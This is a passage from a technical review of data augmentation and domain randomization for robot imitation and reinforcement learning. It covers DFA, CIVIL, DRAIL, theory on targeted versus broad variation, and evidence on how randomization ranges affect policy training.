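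### Fine-tuning with four qualities of flag

Peng and colleagues tested DFA in three domains, all simulated.

| Domain | Task | Values the editor can set |
|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | Reach a goal | 4 colours |
| Minigrid | Pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal | 4 colours |
| VIMA | Put one object on another with a robot arm | 29 shapes and 81 colours |

In VIMA, the policy chooses where the arm picks up an object and where it puts it down, but does not control individual fingers. Copying a demonstration to an object of a new shape is therefore safer than it would be with a real hand, where the grip depends on the shape.

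To find out how good people's flags are, the researchers recruited 20 participants. Each one judged 12 failures, first from the robot's behaviour alone and then with a counterfactual demonstration. The participants did not demonstrate the tasks themselves, because a program supplied the correct run, and they judged relevance to a goal that the researchers had stated, such as "go to any goal". They identified the changed feature more accurately after seeing the counterfactual. Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned policies under four conditions:

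| Condition | What the new examples varied |
|---|---|
| No human | Concepts chosen at random from all those on the list |
| Flags from behaviour alone | The correct concept as often as participants had named it after watching only the failure, and random concepts otherwise |
| Flags after counterfactuals | The correct concept as often as participants had named it with the counterfactual, and random concepts otherwise |
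| Perfect flags | Always the correct concept |

They evaluated each fine-tuned policy on ten tasks sampled from the user's intended goal and reported that more accurate flags made fine-tuning more efficient. According to MIT's own account of the work, *A faster way to teach a robot*, robots learned faster and needed fewer demonstrations from users than with other techniques.

The two human conditions contain less independent evidence than four rows suggest. No policy trained on the actual answers of an individual participant. The researchers measured how often people were right in each domain and used that rate to decide how often the augmentation varied the correct concept. If a share $p$ of the test tasks gets a correct flag and the rest get random augmentation, the expected performance is

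$$P(p) = p\,P_{\text{perfect}} + (1-p)\,P_{\text{random}}$$

where $P_{\text{perfect}}$ and $P_{\text{random}}$ are the results with perfect flags and with none. Whenever perfect flags beat random augmentation, a higher $p$ must give a better expected result. The ordering of the two human conditions therefore follows from the participants' accuracy. What the fine-tuning runs add is the gap between perfect flags and random augmentation, which shows how much knowing the right concept is worth. The calculation also treats mistaken people as if they chose at random, whereas real mistakes may follow a pattern.

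The interpretation of that gap depends on whether each condition received the same number of examples, and Peng and colleagues do not report matching the number. In VIMA, where any of several objects can take 81 colours and 29 shapes, a random draw will usually change something unrelated to the failure. With equal numbers of examples, most of the random augmentation would consist of such changes, and the experiment would show that flags make a fixed number of examples more useful. It would not show whether random augmentation catches up when it can generate many more examples, which is what broad randomization relies on. If random augmentation already had more examples and still did worse, the case for flags would be stronger.

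The comparison also covered only shifts that were irrelevant to the task, such as a recoloured object or a distractor that was not in the way. This probably favours random augmentation. When the user wants the yellow goal, varying its colour at random teaches the agent to ignore the feature the user asked for, and a correct flag prevents that. Such cases motivated asking the user, but the fine-tuning results do not include any.

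The random condition also differs too much from ADR to represent it, because it starts from a policy that has already failed, adds edited copies of one demonstration and varies only visual concepts. Peng and colleagues' experiment supports the narrower claim that fine-tuning can be more efficient when a person correctly identifies the cause of a visual failure than when the same images are changed at random. MIT lists tests on real robots as a next step.

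### Marking what matters

DFA leaves a feature unchanged unless the user flags it as irrelevant. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite default. The teacher indicates what matters while giving the demonstrations, and the training method removes everything else from the images. The method does this before any failure has occurred and needs neither a list of concepts nor a search.

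They built the method to prevent what they call causal confusion, in which a policy bases its actions on something that merely accompanies the real cause. Suppose that a robot must reach for a cup at position $c$, and that in every demonstration a bowl stands at a fixed distance from it. If one measures the bowl's position $b$ from a suitably shifted origin, $b = c$ throughout the training data. Any policy of the form

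$$u = w_1 c + w_2 b, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

then reproduces the demonstrated reach $u$ perfectly. If someone moves the bowl 20 cm and leaves the cup where it was, a policy with $w_2 = 0$ still reaches the cup, one with $w_2 = 0.5$ misses by 10 cm and one with $w_2 = 1$ misses by 20 cm. More demonstrations with the same arrangement cannot separate these policies. Randomizing the bowl's position would, and so does removing the bowl from the training images.

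Dai and colleagues also argue that the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the number of features the policy uses, but their derivation seems to support only a weaker claim. It assumes a linear policy with independent features, where the uncertainty in each weight depends on the amount of data but not on the number of features. The total squared error therefore grows in proportion to the number of features, and keeping it constant requires proportionally more data. Discarding irrelevant features still reduces the data needed, but by less than an exponential factor.

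In CIVIL, the teacher puts small printed tags, which a camera can locate precisely, on objects whose position matters. While steering the robot, the teacher also points out relevant things aloud, for example "pick up the cup" or "look at the light on the coffee machine". A segmentation model (a network that finds named objects in video) draws boxes around whatever the teacher mentioned or tagged. The software blacks out everything outside the boxes and paints over the tags so that the policy doesn't learn to depend on them.

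Training then has two phases. In the first, an encoder network compresses the masked images into a short list of features, and a policy network turns these into actions. Some features must reproduce the positions of the tags. The others can take whatever form helps the policy imitate the teacher, so they can represent things a tag cannot measure, such as whether a light is on.

The finished robot has to work from ordinary camera images, without tags, speech or masks. In the second phase, the encoder $f$ therefore stays fixed and a new network $c_\lambda$ learns to produce the same features from the complete image:

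$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{causal}} = \sum \big\lVert f(x, y') - c_\lambda(x, y) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the state of the robot's joints, $y$ the complete image and $y'$ the masked one. Dai and colleagues expect this to make the new network attend to the regions the teacher marked. The loss does not guarantee that, because if the bowl accompanies the cup in every complete image, the new network can still work out the cup's position from the bowl. They therefore recommend adding "play data", further scenes with the relevant objects marked but no demonstrated actions. These scenes can break the pattern without more demonstrations.

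#### Tests in simulation and on a real arm

The simulated tests compared CIVIL with five baselines, using 10 to 120 demonstrations in the larger tests and training each method ten times. In one task, the robot had to pick up a red block that had always been on the left or right side of the table in the demonstrations. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while every baseline succeeded less than 20% of the time. On the familiar sides, CIVIL succeeded in over 80% of cases and the baselines in over 50%. But CIVIL's second network, which located the block, had also trained on play data with the block in random positions and labeled with its exact location, so it had probably already seen the block in the middle of the table.

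The BYOL baseline augments images without a person's flags. It trains an encoder to give the same features to an image and to a randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copy, whatever the task. BYOL did significantly worse than CIVIL when the robot had to open a drawer if a light bulb was on and move a sliding door if it was off. Dai and colleagues suggest that BYOL's features failed to emphasize the state of the bulb. Random recolouring could cause this, since the bulb is yellow when on and white when off. Ordinary behaviour cloning, with no augmentation, did surprisingly well on the same task.

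In experiments with a real robot arm, the researchers set up the training scenes so that an irrelevant object always accompanied the relevant one. For example, a yellow cup stood behind the button the robot had to press, and a tomato can was present whenever the pan held vegetables to stir. In testing, they moved the irrelevant objects at random. CIVIL trained on 10 demonstrations for the button task and 20 for each of the others, and had a significantly higher success rate than both baselines in all four tasks.

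One of those baselines, Task-VIOLA, was also told which objects the teacher considered relevant, yet it stayed below 15%. It segments those objects while the robot is working, and the segmentation often failed. When the task was to pull a bowl across the table, Dai and colleagues saw it lose track of the bowl as the gripper approached. Task-VIOLA also gives the policy features from the complete image, which include the clutter. How much the teacher's judgement helps therefore depends on how training uses it.

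#### The same five minutes of teaching

Marking objects takes time that a teacher could spend on more demonstrations. To compare the two uses of that time, Dai and colleagues asked ten participants to teach the arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each had five minutes for ordinary demonstrations and another five for demonstrations with tags and speech, including the time to place the tags. They gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations and about 9 with tags and speech.

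The researchers pooled the recordings and drew seven minutes of them for each method, which came to 15 ordinary demonstrations and 13 marked ones. They trained each method three times and tested it on nine table arrangements, three of which had the coffee machine in a new position. CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of trials and behaviour cloning in about 40%. Much of the difference arose at the start of the task, when CIVIL failed to pick up the cup in 15% of trials and behaviour cloning in 48%.

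This is a fairer test of human effort than a comparison with equal numbers of demonstrations, because the time spent marking counts against CIVIL. But the study was small, with 27 trials per method, and eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before. The cup always started in the same place, so some of CIVIL's advantage in grasping it may come from the precise positions that the tags supply rather than from ignoring clutter. The study also did not test using software to randomize the background of the ordinary demonstrations, which would have taken no human time.

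Forgetting to flag an irrelevant feature in DFA only leaves the policy as fragile as it was. Under CIVIL's default, however, the mask deletes a relevant object from the images if the teacher forgets to mention it. Dai and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that the robot could prompt the teacher.

### Different edits for the crop and the background

Both methods leave the relevant objects as they appeared in the demonstrations, except for features the user flags. This is not enough in farming, because no two lettuces look alike. *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning* (Hattori, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) introduces DRAIL, which augments the task-relevant and irrelevant regions of the image differently. The designers choose the augmentations without input from end users.

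A person outlines the task-relevant region in the first frame of each demonstration, and software follows the outline through the remaining frames. This gives a mask $M$ that is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. DRAIL then computes the new image $\tilde{o}$ from the original $o$ as

$$\tilde{o} = p_{\text{rel}}(o \odot M) \oplus p_{\text{irr}}\big(o \odot (1 - M)\big)$$

where $\odot$ cuts out a region by multiplying each pixel by its mask value and $\oplus$ puts the two parts back together. The function $p_{\text{irr}}$ covers the background with fractal patterns, with no attempt at realism. The function $p_{\text{rel}}$ makes a few edits to the crop, which the designers choose so that the recorded action stays correct. DRAIL is thus a mixture of the two strategies: broad variation where a person has judged that nothing matters, and selected variation everywhere else.

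Hattori and colleagues tested it with a camera on the robot's gripper and three tasks. The robot had to grasp and lift an artificial tomato, pull an artificial carrot out of a pot by a marked leaf, and bring the gripper to the base of the most damaged leaf on a real lettuce. $p_{\text{rel}}$ changed the tomato's colour to yellow-green or orange, pasted extra leaves into the carrot's pot, and pasted leaves with little or no damage onto the lettuce. The policies trained on 40 demonstrations for each artificial crop and 23 for the lettuce.

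The baselines were versions of DRAIL without one or both kinds of edit. The table shows success under the test conditions, pooled across the two targets in each artificial task.

| Test | Both edits | Relevant region only | Background only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato of a new colour (20 trials) | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Second carrot in the pot (20 trials) | 95% | 35% | 20% | 0% |
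| New lettuces, choosing the right leaf (15 trials) | 80% | 67% | 53% | 47% |
| New lettuces, aligning the gripper (15 trials) | 73% | 47% | 40% | 40% |

In the artificial tasks, the test scenes also had unfamiliar objects in the background. Every version succeeded in at least 80% of trials for each target in the original scenes, so the large differences appear only when conditions change. The tomato results show most clearly that a wide range of variation cannot make up for leaving out the factor that changes. Heavily randomizing the background did not help a policy that had seen only red tomatoes, while adding two new tomato colours raised success to 80% even with the original background. The lettuce differences are less certain, since each trial accounts for almost seven percentage points.

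Hattori and colleagues also measured how differently each trained encoder represented the test images and the demonstration images. They trained a small network to match the outputs of a second, random network, using the encoder's features for the demonstration images as input. The small network matches well only on features like those it trained on, so a higher error on the test images indicates a larger difference. For the tomato, removing the crop edits made the gap between test and demonstration errors about 300 times larger than with both kinds of edit, while removing only the background edits made it about three times larger. For the lettuce, removing the background edits had no statistically significant effect.

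The crop edits closely matched the test conditions. The test tomatoes were orange or yellow, and the training images included orange and yellow-green ones. The test pots held a second carrot, and the training images had extra leaves. The experiment therefore shows how much a correct diagnosis helps, but not how often designers will make one. No condition randomized the crop and background together without the mask, so the experiment also does not show whether the relevant region needed protection from heavy randomization. Hattori and colleagues choose both the regions and the edits by hand, and propose an automatic search for suitable edits as future work.

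## What statistical theory says about selective and broad variation

DRAIL's designers judged by eye which parts of an image to vary heavily. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023), Gao, Sagawa and colleagues prove when such selectivity helps. They study prediction, not robot control. A "domain" in their setting is one source of data, such as a single camera, and a model trained on some domains must work in others.

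### Four kinds of feature

They sort each feature by whether its distribution differs between domains and whether it helps predict the label in all domains, including those outside the training data. Their main example is identifying animals in photographs from fixed wildlife cameras.

| | Helps predict the label | Does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution in every domain | Object: the animal's appearance | Noise: which way the animal faces |
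| Differs between domains | Robust: type of habitat | Spurious: whether two or three trees are in view |

Habitat helps because some species live only in savanna and others only in forest, and the animal itself is often blurred or half hidden.

All three kinds of augmentation keep the label but randomize different features. Generic augmentation, such as flipping the image, randomizes only the noise. Domain-invariant augmentation randomizes every feature that differs between domains, including habitat. Targeted augmentation randomizes only the spurious features.

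Spurious features mislead a model because it is trained on only a few domains. For example, the number of trees in view is unrelated to the animal species across all possible wildlife cameras, but the two will correlate by chance among a handful of cameras. More photographs from the same cameras do not remove the correlation, because each camera still shows only one combination of habitat and trees.

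### The linear-regression result

In the mathematical version, each domain has robust attributes $\mu_{\text{robust}}$ and spurious attributes $\mu_{\text{spu}}$, drawn independently with variance $\tau^2$. The model sees only noisy readings of them, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The label is

$$y = \beta_{\text{obj}}^\top x_{\text{obj}} + \beta_{\text{robust}}^\top \mu_{\text{robust}} + \varepsilon$$

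where $x_{\text{obj}}$ are the object features and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The spurious attributes do not appear in it.

Gao and colleagues assume a linear model fitted by least squares, unlimited examples from each training domain, and test domains that come from the same distribution as the training domains. They also assume that $\gamma^2 = \tau^2/\sigma^2$ is greater than 1 and that each augmentation redraws exactly the features it should. Their measure is the excess error, which is the expected squared error in new domains minus that of the best possible linear model. Let $D$ be the number of training domains, $p_{\text{dom}}$ the number of features that differ between domains and $p_{\text{robust}}$ the number of those that are useful. All the results share the factor

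$$E_0 = \frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\,\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

- With domain-invariant augmentation, the excess error is exactly $E_0$, whatever the number of domains.
- With generic augmentation or none, it is at least $E_0\,(1 - D/p_{\text{dom}})$ when $D < p_{\text{dom}}$.
- With targeted augmentation, it shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log D / D$ once $D$ is large enough relative to $p_{\text{robust}}$.

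Domain-invariant augmentation lowers accuracy because it pairs each label with a random habitat. Habitat then doesn't predict the label in the training data, so least squares gives it a weight of zero. Adding domains cannot help, because the augmentation removes the link between habitat and label in every domain. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves a similar limit on accuracy for medical models that use only inputs that are stable across domains.

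Targeted augmentation needs fewer domains because it leaves fewer weights to determine. Each domain supplies one combination of attributes, so $D$ domains cannot determine $p_{\text{dom}}$ weights when $D < p_{\text{dom}}$. Randomizing the spurious features sets their weights to zero, which leaves only $p_{\text{robust}}$ weights to determine from the domains.

Targeted augmentation can greatly reduce error. Gao and colleagues ran simulations with 5 useful features, 500 spurious ones and $\gamma^2 = 10$. For these values and 300 training domains, the excess error is, by their formulas, at most 2.3% of $E_0$ with targeted augmentation and at least 40% without augmentation. Their theorem that targeted augmentation outperforms no augmentation applies here only from 240 to 311 domains, but in the simulations the advantage extended well beyond that range.

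Broad variation helped in one case in the simulations. When the training set had only 5,000 examples in total, domain-invariant augmentation beat both generic augmentation and no augmentation, as long as there were few domains.

### One useful feature and one spurious one

Suppose a model has to estimate the dryness of a camera's site, which is +2 for dry sites and −2 for wet ones. Each image gives a vegetation reading, which equals the dryness plus noise, and a brightness reading, which equals the camera's exposure setting (+2 or −2) plus noise. Both noises have variance 1. The training data come from a dry site with a bright camera and a wet site with a dark camera, but all four combinations are equally common in the world.

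In the training data, brightness is exactly as informative as vegetation, so least squares gives each a weight of 4/9. Targeted augmentation redraws the brightness at random, which reduces its weight to zero and raises the weight on vegetation to 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The vegetation weight stays below 1 because the reading is noisy. Domain-invariant augmentation redraws both readings and leaves no usable feature.

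| Augmentation | Weights (vegetation, brightness) | Average estimate at a dry site with a dark camera | Squared error, training sites | Squared error, all sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44, 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 | 2.42 |
| Domain-invariant | 0, 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Targeted | 0.80, 0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The correct estimate in the third column is 2. The unaugmented model has the lowest error at the training sites, where brightness gives a second measurement of dryness, so testing only at those sites would favour the wrong model.

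### Wildlife cameras, hospitals and microphones

Gao and colleagues tested targeted augmentation on three real datasets. For wildlife photographs from 243 training cameras, they cut out each animal and pasted it onto an empty background from a camera that had also recorded that species. For birdsong from nine training microphones, they pasted calls onto recordings from the same region and varied the simulated microphone gain. For tumour detection in tissue slides from three training hospitals, they varied the stain colour but left the cells' shapes unchanged.

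They also tested a broad version of the wildlife and birdsong augmentations, which pasted animals or birdsong onto backgrounds from any camera or region. The table gives results on new cameras, microphones and hospitals. Macro F1 combines missed and false identifications into one score per species, then averages those scores, so rare species count as much as common ones.

| Dataset and measure | No augmentation | Best competing method | Broad pasting | Targeted |
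|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, macro F1 | 30.2% | 33.3% | 34.7% | 36.5% |
| Birdsong, macro F1 | 27.8% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 37.8% |
| Tumours, accuracy | – | 75.3% | – | 90.5% |

Broad pasting scored 1.8 points lower than the selective version on wildlife and 4.1 points lower on birdsong because it also randomized habitat. It still beat no augmentation by 4.5 and 5.9 points, so most of the selective version's gain came from varying the background at all. Broad variation did better here than the linear theory predicts, probably because an animal's appearance often identifies it without the habitat and because real datasets are finite.

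The gains were also smaller for CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and their captions. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned it, targeted augmentation raised tumour accuracy from 96.0% to 97.1% and the wildlife score from 43.5% to 45.5%.

None of these experiments involves robot control. The models label one recording at a time, and a wrong label has no effect on the next input, whereas a robot's mistake changes what it sees next.

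The feature split also differs from the judgement that DFA asks a user to make. A person might well call the background irrelevant because habitat does not make an animal an elephant, but the background still helps to identify the animal. A flag can therefore accurately reflect what the user wants and still remove useful information.

### When removing a spurious feature hurts

The case for targeted augmentation also depends on having enough examples. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a feature that adds no information can increase error when there are fewer examples than features.

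In a version of their example, the target is $2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + 2z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = 0$ and $s = 1$, so the target is 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training picks the smallest. Without $s$, the learned predictor is $2z_1$, which ignores $z_2$. With $s$, it is $z_1 + s = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, which is always correct. But if $s$ had been $z_1 - 2z_2$, the same training example would have produced $2z_1 - 2z_2$, which is worse than leaving $s$ out.

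The effect of removing $s$ therefore depends on how it relates to features that did not vary in training. In Khani and Liang's experiments on photographs of faces and on online comments, removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy, but when the model kept it, accuracy fell substantially if that feature changed at test time. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorems by assuming unlimited examples from each domain.

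### Bounds on the loss from randomized simulation

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) give a theoretical argument for broad randomization. They model a simulator as a set of $M$ environments with the same states, actions and rewards but different dynamics, such as different friction. One environment matches the real world, but nobody knows which. Domain randomization picks an environment with equal probability at the start of each episode and doesn't tell the policy which one it picked. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the highest average reward, and they let the policy base each action on everything it has observed so far in the episode.

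They measure the loss from transfer as

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in one real episode and $V^{*}_{\text{real}}$ is that of the best policy for the real world. An episode has $H$ steps with a reward of at most 1 each, so the worst possible gap is $H$. If the robot can get from any state to any other in at most $K$ steps on average, then

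$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = O\!\left(K\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right)$$

where $O$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Ignoring the logarithm, an episode four times as long can lose only twice as much reward in total, and therefore half as much per step. If every pair of environments responds measurably differently to at least one action, the bound grows only with powers of $\log H$. Chen and colleagues also construct sets of environments in which every policy loses on the order of $\sqrt{KMH}$, so the square root of $H$ is unavoidable in general.

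The proof starts from a hypothetical policy that experiments until it has narrowed down the environment and then acts accordingly. If this policy loses at most $C$ in any environment, it loses at most $MC$ across all $M$ environments. The trained policy has the highest average reward, so its total loss is also at most $MC$. Even if that whole loss fell on the real environment, the gap would be at most $MC$.

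#### Why the policy needs memory

In a simple example, a robot must press one of two identical switches at each of 100 steps. Only the left switch works in half of the simulated environments, and only the right one works in the other half. A policy without memory sees the same scene every time and on average presses the working switch in 50 of the 100 steps. A policy with memory can try one switch and change if it fails, so it loses at most one step.

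Chen and colleagues conclude that their guarantee requires both randomization and memory. Without memory, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to $H$. Dactyl's policy used an LSTM for memory. In control theory, *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) likewise describes collections of linear systems that no single memoryless linear controller can stabilize, although a controller that uses past observations can.

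#### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee requires that the robot can recover from its mistakes. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which the first action is irreversible and only one of $M$ choices is right. Nothing the policy observes before that action identifies the right choice, so it picks wrongly with probability $1 - 1/M$ and may lose the reward for the whole episode.

The real environment also must not be too unusual among the simulated ones. For parameters that vary continuously, such as friction, the main term of the bound is divided by the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one. Tripling the ranges of three independent parameters makes such a draw 27 times less likely and, other things equal, makes that term 27 times larger. The bound is an upper limit, so the actual loss may rise less. But Chen and colleagues also give an example of severe loss in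 which one action is harmful in all but one of more than $4H$ environments. The policy with the best average performance never tries that action, so it does badly if the exception is the real environment.

Later theory accordingly favours ranges that match the designers' uncertainty. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies linear systems whose parameters the designers estimate from experiments. Its bound on the extra control cost includes a term that grows with the variance of the randomized parameters. If the range shrinks as the estimates improve, randomization uses large amounts of data as efficiently as possible. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) instead fits the distribution to recordings from the real system. It proves that the fitted distribution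 converges on the true parameters as recordings accumulate, provided they contain enough information to tell different parameters apart.

### Why the results do not contradict each other

"Randomize" means different things in the two theories. Domain-invariant augmentation replaces a habitat but keeps the old label, which breaks the relationship between them. Chen and colleagues' simulator draws a new friction value and then computes its effects. This preserves the relationship between friction and the correct action, and lets the policy infer the friction from how an object moves.

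Gao and colleagues' result is therefore about which features a predictor may use. Chen and colleagues' result is about whether a controller can identify its environment while acting in it, and a classifier given a single photograph cannot experiment in this way.

The theories also differ in what they assume is scarce. Gao and colleagues have few training domains, because each is a real place with a real camera, and selective variation makes better use of them. Chen and colleagues allow unlimited practice in every simulated environment and assume that one of these matches the real environment, so their bound does not cover physical effects that the simulator leaves out.

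Both effects can occur in the same robot. A wet mug is glossy and slippery, so gloss is a useful warning. If a simulator draws gloss and friction independently, as ADR does with all its parameters, gloss no longer predicts friction and the policy learns to ignore gloss. A policy with memory can still detect that the mug is slippery once it starts to slide, and then tighten its grip. If the mug falls and breaks first, the mistake is irreversible and Chen and colleagues' guarantee does not apply. Drawing gloss and friction jointly, so that wet mugs are both glossy and slippery in simulation, would preserve the warning.

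## How too much variation makes a policy harder to fit

Chen and colleagues' guarantee assumes that training finds the policy with the highest average reward. With wide ranges, even that policy may be a compromise, because it has to take the same action in environments where different actions work best. Training may also fail to find a good policy that exists. A policy that can identify which environment it is in avoids the compromise, but if training fails, the same policy has to be made easier to learn.

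### One push for every mass

Suppose a robot has to push objects that look alike, and the ideal force equals the object's mass $m$. The masses are uniformly distributed between $1-w$ and $1+w$. A policy that cannot tell them apart must use a single force $f$, and its mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-m)^2\big] = (f-1)^2 + \frac{w^2}{3}$$

Setting $f = 1$ removes the first term, but no choice of force removes the second. That second term is 0.013 when $w = 0.2$ and 0.12 when $w = 0.6$, so tripling the range makes the unavoidable error nine times as large.

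In this version the compromise is still exactly right for an object of average mass, but that changes if errors in one direction are worse. Suppose pushing too hard can topple the object, so its penalty per unit of error is three times that of pushing too softly. The expected penalty is then lowest at $f = 1 - w/2$, where the policy pushes too hard only a quarter of the time. This force is 0.9 for the narrow range and 0.7 for the wide one. A policy trained on the wide range therefore pushes an average object 30% too softly, to avoid toppling light objects it may never handle. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* describes the same tendency in robots, where a policy trained across very different dynamics may favour actions that are safe under all of them and so behave conservatively even on the nominal robot, the one that matches the designers' best estimates.

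Memory can help a policy avoid this kind of compromise. The first push is still a guess, but if it reveals the mass, every later push can be exact, and the average squared error over ten pushes falls from $w^2/3$ to $w^2/30$. According to the same lecture notes, memory alone doesn't guarantee this improvement, because the history has to contain informative measurements and the policy has to be trained to use them. For instance, a gripper hovering above an object gets no information about its mass.

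Dactyl's policy adapted to its environment within a few cube flips, but some problems remained. When Akkaya and colleagues disabled a random joint from the start of a simulated trial, the policy kept improving over all 50 flips but never matched its performance with an intact hand. Some of that gap may be unavoidable, since a hand with a dead joint can do less. They also noticed that the real hand seemed more likely to drop the cube after struggling with one face for a while. They suggest that the policy had by then lost information about flipping, after observing a nearly motionless cube for several seconds, but they did not count these drops.

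Varying an action-preserving factor does not force a policy to compromise. If objects of every colour need the same force, one policy can be exactly right for all of them, however many colours the designers add. If randomizing colour makes a policy worse at its task, the cause must be training or the limits of the network.

### Three sets of ranges for a walking robot

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, measured how widening the randomization ranges degrades a policy for TOCABI, a 180 cm tall humanoid robot weighing about 100 kg. They randomized the same physical properties over narrow, medium ("reference") and wide ranges. The table gives some of the ranges and the root-mean-square error in forward speed.

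| Ranges | Friction and link mass, relative to nominal | Motor strength | Longest command delay | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | ±10% | 5 ms | 0.3452 m/s |
| Reference | 0.6 to 1.4 | ±20% | 10 ms | 0.2013 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | ±30% | 15 ms | 0.2651 m/s |

Compared with the reference ranges, the wide ranges raised the error by 32% and the narrow ones by 71%. Too little variation therefore did more harm than too much, even though the two settings are about equally far from the reference. Sideways speed and turning hardly changed.

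The figure of 0.2013 also appears in the researchers' test of a nominal robot in MuJoCo, a different physics engine from the one they trained in. If all three figures come from that test, narrow ranges may have done poorly because they didn't cover the differences in physics between the two engines.

Cha and colleagues attribute the worse speed tracking under wide ranges to conservative behaviour. Their policies include a recurrent network that summarizes past observations, so memory did not fully prevent the problem. But training that was too short for the wider ranges could also cause poor tracking, and the error alone does not distinguish the two explanations. The researchers had also adjusted the reference ranges to balance robustness against precision on this robot, so those ranges may not be best for another.

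### Why wide ranges slow training down

Each training update relies on a limited sample of environments, and in wide ranges the samples disagree more. In the pushing example, a sampled object of mass $m$ contributes a gradient of $2(f-m)$, which moves the force towards that object's own ideal. Averaged over a batch of $B$ objects, the gradient has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{2w}{\sqrt{3B}}$$

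Tripling $w$ triples this noise, and returning it to its original level takes nine times as many objects per update. The signal can also be too weak if a beginner policy drops the block immediately in most environments. Nearly all its attempts then score the same, so the scores are little help in identifying the better actions.

Akkaya and colleagues used the block task to test how the width of the randomization ranges affects training time. They took the ranges that ADR had reached at four stages, with geometric mean widths of 0.41, 0.87, 1.13 and 1.36 on the algorithm's internal scale. They trained a new policy from scratch on each fixed set of ranges and compared all four with a regular ADR run. Every policy trained for the same amount of time, and the researchers scored them throughout on the same simulated environments, which used the manual ranges from 2018.

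The wider the fixed ranges, the longer the policy took to learn. The ADR run reached high scores much sooner than any fixed-range run, even the one with the narrowest ranges. Since the fixed ranges came from ADR, its advantage must come from the order in which the policy trained on the environments. Akkaya and colleagues suspect that training from scratch would never succeed on a hard enough task with wide enough ranges, because the policy would get no useful signal at the start. In their experiment, wider ranges only slowed learning. The experiment was run only in simulation, so it does not show how the fixed-range policies would have done on the real hand.

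A curriculum such as ADR's addresses the weak signal by widening the ranges only as the policy improves. At each stage the policy can handle most of the environments, so its successes and failures are informative. According to the lecture notes, a curriculum can advance too quickly for the policy to keep learning, and a policy can forget the simpler cases as harder ones take over. ADR keeps the early environments in its ranges as it widens them, but it samples them less and less often. If ten ranges each double in width, only one uniform draw in 1,024 falls within all ten original ranges.

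Cha and colleagues preserve easy cases by leaving half of their simulated robots undisturbed, which they describe as necessary for learning a proper gait. For the other half, networks with random weights add disturbances to the joint torques, much as in Dactyl's training. In the nominal MuJoCo test, the resulting policy had a forward-speed error of 0.1337 m/s, compared with 0.2013 m/s for the reference randomization. Strong variation in training thus need not make a robot less precise in ordinary conditions. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the undisturbed half, because the two methods also used different kinds of disturbance.

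A curriculum does not make the final problem easier, and a policy's error in simulation can keep rising as the randomization ranges grow, though this is not always a bad sign. As ADR widened the image randomization for the Rubik's cube, the vision network's average orientation error on simulated images rose from 5.02° to 15.76°, which Akkaya and colleagues attributed to the harder images. Meanwhile, its error on real photographs fell from 8.93° to 7.48°.

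### Randomized policies that lost on their own training ranges

In two older studies of simulated robots, training failed in ways that compromise cannot explain. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, randomized body mass and friction for three standard robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. They tested the resulting policies, and others trained without randomization, on a grid of masses and frictions covering the randomized ranges, and averaged the scores over ten training runs.

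| Robot | Trained without randomization | Trained with randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,182 | 2,662 |
| Half Cheetah | 5,659 | 3,864 |
| Ant | 6,336 | 6,743 |

Randomization helped two of the robots but made the Half Cheetah 32% worse, even though the randomized policy had trained on the test conditions and the other policy had not. Neither policy had memory, so some compromise between slippery and rough ground was inevitable. But the policy trained without randomization averaged 5,659 on the same conditions, so the best memoryless policy must score at least that much. Training with randomization fell about 1,800 points short because it failed to find a better policy that was available.

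The randomized policy performed well at low friction and much worse elsewhere. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that training for a high average encouraged it to specialize in part of the range, and they blame optimization difficulties for at least some of the damage. When they replaced the friction multiplier's range of 0.1 to 0.9 with a wider one, 0.5 to 1.5, randomization produced the most robust policy of all the methods they compared, so the width of the range was not the problem. Unlike the first range, the second leaves out the most slippery ground and includes the robot's normal friction, a multiplier of 1.

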